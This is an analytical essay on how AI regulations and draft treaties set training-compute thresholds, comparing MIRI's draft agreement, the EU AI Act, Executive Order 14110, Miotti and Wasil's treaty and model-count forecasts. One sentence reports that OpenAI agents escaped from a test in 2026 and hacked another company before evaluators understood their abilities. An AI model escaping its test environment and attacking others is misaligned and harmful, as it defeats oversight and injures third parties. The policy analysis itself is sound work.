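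The general ban starts at 10^24 FLOP because models near the state of the art in August 2025 had been trained with more than that. Scher and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24, and describe their limit as "slightly below" it, though it is a third of V3's total. V3 came close to the best models in ability with less than 1/150 of the compute used for Grok 4, so a limit based on V3 is far lower than one based on the largest training runs.

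They also expect that no model trained with 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods would be dangerous. They base this on the performance of existing models, many of them larger.

The remaining gap is meant as a buffer against better methods, but it is thin. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, and they imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as V3 after one year, so the buffer would be gone by about the time the ban began. After two years, the same run would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, nearly twice what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B.

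Scher and colleagues expect future models trained at the threshold to be more capable, "potentially much more", and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites recent data suggesting an even faster trend. They rely on a separate ban on some AI research to slow these gains, and on officials' power to change the thresholds. When their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that better development methods could weaken it.

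Drafters cannot calculate a more exact compute limit. Developers predict the performance of a large model with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs. MIRI explains that these formulas predict how well a model guesses text, and someone would still have to connect that score to an ability such as automating AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have changed. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard.

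Uncertainty is a reason to set a low limit, but it does not favour 10^24 over 10^23 or any other low number. The MIRI team chose 10^24 based on existing models and their wish to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without much greater risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that they are betting nobody could build a superintelligence below that limit using the methods that exist when the agreement starts. They also call all their numbers guesses that negotiators should revisit.

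Other goals would lead to other limits. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want a limit low enough that no new model ever surpasses existing ones, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI's team wants only to prevent unacceptably dangerous models. It hopes that today's best models fall short of that level of danger but does not know by how much, so it sets its limit below the frontier as a precaution.

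Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The team chose this figure to leave ordinary users alone. A hobbyist would not reach it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code beforehand, estimate the compute and give officials supervised access to all its training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

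The monitored band would also show officials whether methods were still improving despite the research ban. If models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP kept getting better from year to year, officials would have a reason to lower the other lines.

### What happens to the models already above 10^24

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Under their draft, people could keep using all of them and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

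Their main reason is that developers have published the weights of many of these models, so copies exist on computers all over the world and no inspector could collect them. But large modifications need many chips for a long time, so an authority that monitors the chips can prevent them.

This reason applies to open models such as DeepSeek-V3, but not to closed models such as Grok 4, whose weights sit on company servers and which a government could order the company to switch off. The case for keeping closed models in service rests on weighing benefits against drawbacks. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the safe use of existing AI, and they call their plan a compromise between political viability and efficacy. They also believe that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned them.

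The agreement depends heavily on the belief that existing models are not dangerous to run. Its limits apply to training, so they would do little about a model that was already dangerous. The paper accepts that governments would then have to control the use of models too, with more invasive measures, and gives this as one reason to stop early. But the agreement exempts every model trained before it takes effect, so the exemption would now include GPT-6 Astra and would grow to include whatever companies train during the negotiations. Companies would also have a reason to finish their largest runs before the agreement takes effect.

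The limit on post-training is very tight for such models. Even at the 1% of pre-training compute that Heim and Koessler considered usual, fine-tuning Grok 4 would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or fifty times the limit. DeepSeek probably used several times the limit to turn V3 into R1. A company could still adapt an old model to a narrow task, but could hardly produce a new generation from it.

Scher and colleagues intend the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training for models that predate the agreement, but their wording applies it to any model, including new ones that officials have approved. A developer who pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be well within the general limit but could add only 10^23 FLOP in any one post-training run. Because the limit applies to each run, a developer might try a series of runs just below it. Those runs would exceed 10^22 FLOP, so they would need approval,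 which inspectors could refuse.

The training limits don't stop people from getting more out of an old model without changing its weights. For example, the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting. A company could keep writing better instructions for a model, or connect it to better software, while the agreement lasted.

The draft would also let officials authorise carve-outs for specific kinds of work, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else that the head of the agreement's technical body considers safe. A carve-out could permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band.

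The team made these procedures stricter as it revised them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same three numbers. It let a developer start a monitored run if officials had not replied within 30 days, although they could extend the deadline. A 15-member council could grant carve-outs by a two-thirds vote. In the November draft, silence no longer counts as approval, and either the United States or China can veto a carve-out. A hospital consortium in Brazil that wanted to train a large diagnostic model would need both governments to accept it.

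### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a ban this low is that it gives up too much. Scher and colleagues agree that their plan would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, possibly for decades. They reply that many experts see around a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, a level of risk that no one accepts in fields such as nuclear power. Existing models would remain available, and researchers could still develop narrow applications.

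The 10% figure is less settled than this argument requires. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, though even 1% would be very high for a risk of this kind.

The figure also describes the danger of AI development as a whole, but a negotiator choosing between a ban at 10^24 and one at 10^25 needs to know how much danger the runs between those two numbers would add. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B both fall in that range. MIRI argues that nobody can estimate this, and that a limit set too high could not be corrected after someone had trained a dangerous model. Negotiators could raise a limit that proved too low. This is a good argument for starting low, but a weaker one for staying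 there for decades, because the benefits lost would grow every year.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stopping now rather than waiting until models look more dangerous. Developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a later stop might come too late. Chips also keep spreading to more places, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce.

Small developers have a different complaint. Hobbyists rarely own sixteen H100s, but MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, which would reach the monitored band after a week of training. A start-up could rent the chips instead. Both would then need inspectors from two governments on site and approval for a run that costs less than the inspectors' travel. The carve-outs could relieve some of this, for instance by presuming approval for academic work. Otherwise, small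 developers would bear a much larger share of the burden than under the EU Act, where the duties begin at a thousand times the compute.

MIRI accepts that burden because better methods could keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities, until a small laboratory could build what only a large company can build now. Monitoring runs in the band would warn officials before that happened. A lighter rule, such as requiring a description of each run, might provide much of the same warning with fewer inspectors, but it would not let officials check the code.

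The largest obstacle is probably political. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they believe both would act if their leaders understood the risk. MIRI says governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or near miss changes their minds, and it proposes a gradual path. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify.

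Leaving existing models in use makes the ban easier to accept, for the same reason that analysts expected a training pause in 2026 to do AI companies little immediate harm. The MIRI ban would be harder on them in the long run. A limit just above the frontier would still let a company replace its best model with a newly trained one of the same size, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would not. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have no full successor, and its owner could only update it with small amounts of post-training.

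Some critics worry that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, since it involves tracking chips and monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their argument depends on superintelligence being possible soon, which many of the people most worried about government monitoring doubt.

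### The same number as a report and as a ban

The treaty proposals also use 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict limit at that level. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, which gives the classification some credibility, but the original proposal is less definite. In their section on thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, and crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". They do not derive the number or compare it with particular models. Their co-author Joep Meindertsma belongs to PauseAI, whose own proposal uses the same figure.

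Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as the trigger for a pause for two reasons. Advanced AI has no long record of accidents and known faults like the one engineers use to measure the risk of flying, and tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that testers think of. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of ability only to adjust the compute limit as methods improve.

They would also build the limit into the hardware. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would count the operations that went into a model and stop the run if it was about to exceed the authorised total. They expect these processors, which do not exist yet, to need several years of research. A simpler version would use the chip's built-in software to allow each chip a fixed number of operations, after which its owner would have to apply for a new licence, but a well-funded cheat might tamper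 with the software.

In the EU, a company could train a new model the size of GPT-4, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and sell it as long as it notified the Commission and carried out the required evaluations. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives an example in which American companies would only have to register such a run in a government database. If chips enforced a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, the run would stop a little under halfway through.

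The Commission's reason for the 10^25 line, that models above it are poorly understood, is enough to justify a reporting duty. Supporters of a ban at the same number would have to explain why nobody may train another model the size of GPT-4, which people have been using since 2023.

A ban can reasonably allow GPT-4 and forbid a new model of about the same size, because better training methods would make the new model more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, 10^25 FLOP in early 2026 achieved about as much as 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2023, roughly thirteen times GPT-4's total. This argument holds only if methods have improved that much, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new model would be.

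The two rules also treat existing models differently. The EU imposes duties on companies whose models are already on the market, whereas the MIRI ban restricts future models and leaves current ones in use. The EU rule would therefore be more useful to a government worried about a model already in use, and a ban to one worried about that model's successor.

Under the EU Act, a company can also defend its model with test results, because the model exists by the time the argument takes place. Under a ban, nobody can test the model because it hasn't been trained. Scher and colleagues go further, stating in their definitions that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A company that believed its planned model was harmless would have to persuade officials to grant a carve-out before training began, using evidence from smaller or older models.

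## Setting the line at an estimated danger point

Drafters can also set a limit at the amount of training compute where they estimate that the harm they want to prevent becomes possible, whatever models exist at the time. The size of existing models depends on how much has been spent on AI. If investors had put in a tenth as much money before 2023, GPT-4 might have used 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit just above GPT-4 would then have been ten times lower, although the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous would have been the same.

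Nuclear regulators use this approach, starting from the harm they want to prevent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for a reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. That goal does not depend on the size of existing reactors.

Legislators working on AI had no such goal to start from. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought governments had chosen theirs for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis. A MIRI team member replied that they hoped the explanation would also help current regulators, because it focused on safety.

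To base a limit on a harm, the drafter has to estimate which ability would make the harm possible and how much training compute would produce that ability. The second estimate is very uncertain, as the gap in compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 suggests, and the compute needed falls each year as methods improve. A limit based on danger should therefore come down over time, unlike a limit based on the largest models, which goes up.

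### The Danger Threshold in Miotti and Wasil's treaty

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023, sets two compute thresholds. Its preamble describes risks at least as severe as nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics. The lower threshold, called the Danger Threshold, starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system above it would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The upper one, the Moratorium Threshold, starts at 10^24 FLOP, and governments would prohibit everything above it.

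Miotti and Wasil do not link their 10^21 FLOP limit to any dangerous ability. The only reason for it in the treaty's text is that compute is a proxy for what a model can do. A run of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $400 at rough late-2026 prices, and sixteen H100s at half speed would finish it in 17 hours.

A number that low makes sense only for someone who thinks danger could begin at almost any amount of compute. Another commenter on MIRI's explanation, for example, believes superintelligence may be possible with 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, and concludes that plans should not depend on enforcing a limit at that level. Two of the treaty proposals place their bans at 10^27 FLOP, ten million times higher.

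The Moratorium Threshold is stricter than MIRI's ban, although both set the line at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would have governments prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above it, with no exemption for existing models. GPT-4 was trained with about 21 times that much compute, so signatories would have had to withdraw a product that people were already using. This follows from setting the line at a danger point, because if unacceptable danger starts at 10^24 FLOP, a model that passed it before the treaty is no safer than one that passes it afterwards.

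The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they need. It sets compute limits because inspectors can check them, and the parties would review the limits every year. A proposed international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. In a companion paper from the same year, Miotti and Wasil reserve development above 10^24 FLOP for a single international consortium.

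### How two proposals arrived at 10^27

Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* with three co-authors. According to its published summary, the first set of measures should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Under the plan's four safety conditions, no AI may improve other AIs, break out of its environment or operate without bounds, and developers must keep the general intelligence of their systems below a superhuman level. The compute thresholds mainly serve the last condition. Developers would need a licence above 10^25 FLOP and could not train above 10^27.

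Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate licence, with no FLOP threshold, for modifications that make a model more capable. A developer could therefore need permission for a small change to an old model if the change added a significant ability. This rule tracks the danger more closely than the numerical ones do.

Miotti's two proposals aim at a similar harm, yet the ban in the second is a thousand times higher than in the first. The danger point cannot have risen by that much, since better methods should have lowered it. But the largest known training run grew about 22-fold between GPT-4 and Grok-3, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have looked far more drastic in 2025 than in 2023. The change seems more likely to reflect what was feasible than a new estimate of danger.

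In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 FLOP in a footnote to the chapter that sets out his limits, *How to not build AGI*. The amount is "larger than any currently trained AI system", and he adds that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. He is concerned about a runaway superintelligence that nobody can control, but he bases the number on the models that existed when he wrote.

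Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* contains much of the first estimate that a danger-based limit needs. It lists abilities in which AI still falls short of human experts and gives odds for how developers will reach human level in each. For self-direction, the ability to develop and pursue one's own goals, he gives 40% to scaling up current techniques, 45% to combining them with other known techniques and 15% to inventing new ones. From the list he concludes that AI is on track for broadly above-human intelligence through existing or known methods. He does not say how much compute this would take. A cap on training compute also restrains scaling much more than it restrains combining known techniques, which he considers the slightly more likely route to self-direction.

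Aguirre's ban at 10^27 FLOP is a backstop against the most extreme outcome, and he doesn't claim that it would stop every dangerous system. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and says that a limit would have to be quite low to prevent AI capable of serious social disruption. For such systems he relies on other rules. Developers would report their compute above 10^25 FLOP, and a licensing scheme would sort models by capability, with duties ranging from a simple notice to quantitative guarantees of safety. Companies would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm even without fault, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

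Both proposals also limit speed, and the speed limits show how the authors fitted the numbers together.

| Proposal | Rule | Training line (FLOP) | Speed line (FLOP/s) | Time to reach the training line at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 10^25 | 10^17 | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10^27 | 10^19 | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Oversight | 10^25 | 10^18 | 116 days |
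| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 10^27 | 10^20 | 116 days |

Within each proposal, the two pairs give exactly the same time. Aguirre explains that his lower training figure is what a cluster at the lower speed would reach in several months. Such a cluster would contain about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at a cost of roughly $5 million. This is a sensible way to match a hardware limit to a training limit, but it doesn't help locate the danger point, because multiplying all four of his numbers by ten would leave the times unchanged.

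Aguirre's speed limit has a separate purpose because it also applies to finished models in use, and a faster system can do more before anyone notices a problem. He sets the limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, but doesn't estimate what speed would be too fast.

### Whether 10^27 is still above every model

In practice, the ban at 10^27 FLOP was another limit just above existing models. That figure is about 48 times GPT-4's estimated compute but only about twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured for leading language models, developers would go from Grok 4's compute to the limit in about five months.

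No estimate in Epoch AI's database exceeds 10^27 FLOP, but two rougher figures do, at least in part. A forum writer guessed 1.3 × 10^27 for a current Anthropic model, and William Fithian's remark about the chips behind GPT-6 Astra implies between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^27. Neither figure is reliable enough for a regulator to act on. If the guess is right, or if Astra's total was in the upper part of its range, a developer has passed the ban's threshold without producing the runaway superintelligence that the ban was meant to prevent.

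Aguirre's way of counting compute makes it more likely that someone has crossed his line. The appendices to Keep the Future Human define training compute as all the compute that went into a model, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If another AI model produced some of the training data, the compute behind that data counts too, going back until a human made a significant change to the material. Public estimates usually cover much less. A developer whose main run used 6 × 10^26 FLOP could be over the limit if it trained on the output of an earlier model trained with a similar amount of compute.

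A limit set for safety should leave a margin, so the first model trained with more than 10^27 operations should usually be harmless. Its safety would not prove that the limit was too low. But a drafter who wanted to raise the limit to 10^28 would have no better basis for that number than for the old one.

### The biological line in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. The White House was worried that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. These models learn from specialised data and can be useful to a biologist at a small fraction of the size of a general chatbot, so the general threshold would have missed almost all of them.

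This is the clearest danger-based line in any of the laws. The officials lowered the threshold a thousandfold because of what the models could do, even though the models were small. Aguirre similarly suggests that an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and does not act on its own.

The order chose the field because of its danger, but it did not explain how it arrived at 10^23 or identify an ability that appears at that size. A poor guess had small consequences because a company only had to report its plans and safety tests. A run of that size would cost about $40,000 at late-2026 prices, which many university laboratories could afford, so a ban at the same number would have needed much better evidence.

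The word "primarily" also creates a sharp cutoff. If a developer added enough ordinary text to make biological sequences a minority of the training data, the limit would be a thousand times higher, although the model might have learned just as much biology. A large general model can give dangerous help with biology without ever being trained mainly on sequences.

When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the biological line ended too. The provisions described above from state laws based on the 10^26 threshold set no lower line for biology, so they would not cover a specialised model below 10^26 FLOP.

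### Treaties that leave the number open

Some drafters avoid a number because they cannot justify one. In a proposal reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their lines by risk alone. Only an international joint laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. These lines match the harm exactly, but a company planning a training run would not know whether its model would cross them.

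*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty as a middle course. The treaty would include a compute threshold, but the national AI safety institutes would choose the figure, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits, and the results would determine whether development could continue.

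The institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings and its answers. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models. Unlike the plans for a joint laboratory, it would not exempt any international institute.

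This arrangement uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, so the treaty does not have to specify in advance how much compute is too much.

The proposal is less clear about inconclusive audits. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the pause follows when they determine that the model does pose such a risk, which shifts the burden to the institutes. Many real results would support neither conclusion. A test might show that a model gives some help with a cyberattack, but not how much difference that help would make.

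### The dangerous capabilities declared in 2026

Developers now declare some of their own models dangerous on the basis of tests. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated that model as "High" on its cyber risk scale as a precaution. By September, according to *Path to Astra*, it had rated GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", which none of its earlier models had reached. Anthropic wrote in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

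Neither company has published the training compute of these models. GPT-5.3-Codex does not have even a rough public estimate like those for the 2025 models. Rough inferences put both Astra and an Anthropic model that is "probably Mythos 5" near 10^27 FLOP.

If those inferences are about right, a ban at 10^27 would have let a developer come very close to training a model with critical cyber abilities, and perhaps train one. Miotti and Aguirre did not design their bans to prevent cyberattacks, so this does not mean the bans would have failed at their purpose. It suggests that the danger point for cyberattacks comes at a lower level of compute than the one they had in mind, so a drafter who cared most about cyberattacks would want a lower limit.

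It is hard to say how much lower. OpenAI's designation depends on what Astra can do, and some of that ability may come from post-training on programming and security tasks, or from better methods, rather than the size of the run. A developer might get the same result from 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To estimate where the danger begins, a regulator would need results and compute figures for many models of different sizes, not just one.

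A compute line at 10^26 operations would probably have included Astra and Mythos 5, since the estimated training compute of each is about ten times higher. The laws in California and New York therefore probably cover the models that their developers consider most dangerous, although the drafters based the number on the size of models in 2023. The laws would not distinguish those models from Grok 4, which is also above 10^26.

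### Testing for danger directly

A government could ignore compute and test models for the ability it fears. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds too.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and her co-authors at Berkeley recommend comparing what people can do with a model against a suitable base case. For a biological weapon, that might be what a novice can do with textbooks and a search engine. They advise a margin of safety and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting. But they warn that for rare or new catastrophes, a risk estimate may give only a very broad range and no clear line. Drafters have the same difficulty with compute, which is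 a less direct measure of harm.

The United States tests capability directly with a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the questions and keeps the benchmark from becoming a public list of dangerous tasks, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a high score corresponds to a real danger. If the government also keeps the pass mark secret, companies will find it hard to plan.

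In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, consider a different ability, the automation of AI research itself. They say any slowdown should have two parts. First, the government would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Second, if a company's work crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

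They chose the ability to automate AI research because it could speed up AI progress with little warning. A compute line is a poor way to detect this ability, because a model that finds better training methods reduces the compute that its successor needs. The next model could then be more dangerous and still stay under the line.

Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, and they want preparations that would be a small burden if the danger never appears. Companies hold most of the information needed to set the thresholds, so Fist and colleagues want developers to publish how far they have automated their research and how they manage the risks. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would make some of this reporting compulsory. It would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially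 speed up or automate AI research. This requirement is based on what the model can do and includes no FLOP threshold.

Direct tests also have weaknesses. Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous use. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose argument *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises, points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

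Such a trial would be slow, and Miotti and Wasil object to making the government prove danger. They want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They think the best evidence would be an explanation of how a system reaches its conclusions. They admit that developers cannot yet provide one, so they would accept broader risk assessments in the meantime.

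### The reply that a test comes after training

The main objection to relying on tests is that someone has to build the dangerous model first, which is why MIRI's team limits compute instead. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it. He calls building a system and only then deciding whether it is deeply unsafe "a dangerous road".

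The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI identified Astra's cyber abilities before its public release and restricted access to them, which is how a system of tests should work. But the OpenAI agents that hacked another company that summer had escaped from a test, so the harm came before release, while the evaluators were still finding out what the agents could do.

Testing during training, as the conditional treaty requires, would shorten that period. Auditors could examine a model after a tenth of the planned compute and again after a third, and stop the run if a worrying ability appeared. This works well if abilities grow gradually, but a sudden jump, such as the one in arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, could happen between two tests. Post-training can also add abilities after the last audit, so approval would have to expire when the developer changed the model.

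Auditors would also need to know about a run before it started, and they could not use a test to choose which runs to attend. They would still need a compute threshold or some other measure available in advance. The threshold could be much lower than 10^27, since a developer with a harmless model would lose only the time and cost of the audits.

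## Letting the line move with the largest models

Auditors can examine only a limited number of models, and a fixed compute threshold covers more of them every year. According to Epoch AI, developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and released more than 40 in 2023. By May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above that threshold, so a law that used it in 2020 to cover exceptional models would now cover hundreds of ordinary ones.

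One remedy is to let the threshold rise as the largest models grow, so that it always covers roughly the same number of them.

### How many models a fixed line will cover

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows the largest training runs growing fivefold a year, which makes them ten times bigger about every 17 months. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used all of it for one run, at the 40% of rated speed that Clark assumed, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the EU's figure for staying fixed while the frontier moves this fast.

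In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models the European and American thresholds would cover. They projected the total compute that companies would use for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to increase every year.

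A month later, Epoch AI published a forecast that starts from the largest training run. They estimated its compute by multiplying the money a developer would spend on hardware by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. They assumed that other models would fall below the largest one in the same pattern as they have since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. They then drew as many models from that pattern as they expected developers to publish.

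The result depends on how the AI industry develops, so the paper works out three scenarios. It counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
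| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The researchers first assumed about $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but cut both after calculating how much electricity all the training would need. The 2030 totals depend less on spending on the largest cluster than on how many models developers publish and how they divide compute among them. By then, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount of training compute for a notable model, so most models above it would be far from the frontier.

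The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030, so its total for the end of 2028 would probably be near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

Raising the compute threshold once would help only briefly. In Epoch's median scenario, models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP appear a year after those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

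### The counts so far

The last detailed public count, from Epoch AI, ends in mid-2025. It lists 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and the compilers could not rule out another 22. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers had added about 14 models a year. Reaching even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year, which seems plausible given how fast data centres have grown.

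The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to check. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch thinks Opus 4 could have used anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Counting Grok 4 brings the total to three. Epoch's median forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The true numbers may well be close to those forecasts, but outsiders cannot tell without compute figures for the 2026 models.

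Some evidence suggests that the method works over short periods. When Epoch AI's researchers applied a simplified version of it to data from before 2023, their predictions of how many new models would pass four high thresholds in 2024 were off by five on average. Predictions based on data up to 2019 were off by 8.5.

Both forecasts also count models rather than developers, which may exaggerate the work for a regulator. Twelve developers made the 33 models on the list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Duties to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor fall on the company, so a regulator enforcing them would have dealt with twelve companies. The growing number of models is a bigger problem for duties that apply to each model, such as the evaluations in the EU AI Act.

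The count also depends on what qualifies as a new model. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and the post-trained R1 as one model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as a distinct one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A regulator who counted every released version would have far more models to supervise than in either forecast.

### A line at one-tenth of the largest run

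Kumar and Manning also tested a frontier-connected line, a threshold set at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They chose one-tenth, which would cover anyone training a model with at least that share of the record compute. The threshold would rise whenever someone broke the record.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. A regulator could hire enough staff for that many models and expect to need about as many staff three years later.

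Epoch's scenarios suggest that the count could be less steady. With the same one-tenth cutoff, the median scenario has 11 models near the frontier in 2030, while the conservative one has three and the aggressive one has 56. The number stays level only if companies near the top keep pace with the leader. If the leader slowed down and a dozen rivals caught up, a relative threshold would also cover many more models.

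The table applies the one-tenth rule to the largest known run at each date, using the compute estimates above.

| Largest known run | Announced | Threshold at one-tenth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^25 |

The threshold would have jumped ninefold when xAI released Grok-3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have gone from well above it to below it. Drafters would have to decide whether a model stays covered after a larger one appears. If it does, the number of covered models keeps growing, as it would under a fixed threshold. If it doesn't, a company could be released from its duties because a competitor trained a larger model.

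A law could also set its limit by rank. Epoch AI's database, for example, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. Such a law would guarantee a short list, but a company near the cutoff could not know whether its model was on the list without knowing how much compute its rivals had used.

The one-tenth rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. If GPT-6 Astra's training compute was about 10^27 FLOP, as a rough inference from its chips suggests, the threshold should now be 10^26, twice what the public figures imply. A developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would need OpenAI's unpublished number to know its duties. A regulator could fix this by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing one threshold each year, so that companies could plan ahead.

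### When the largest run stops growing

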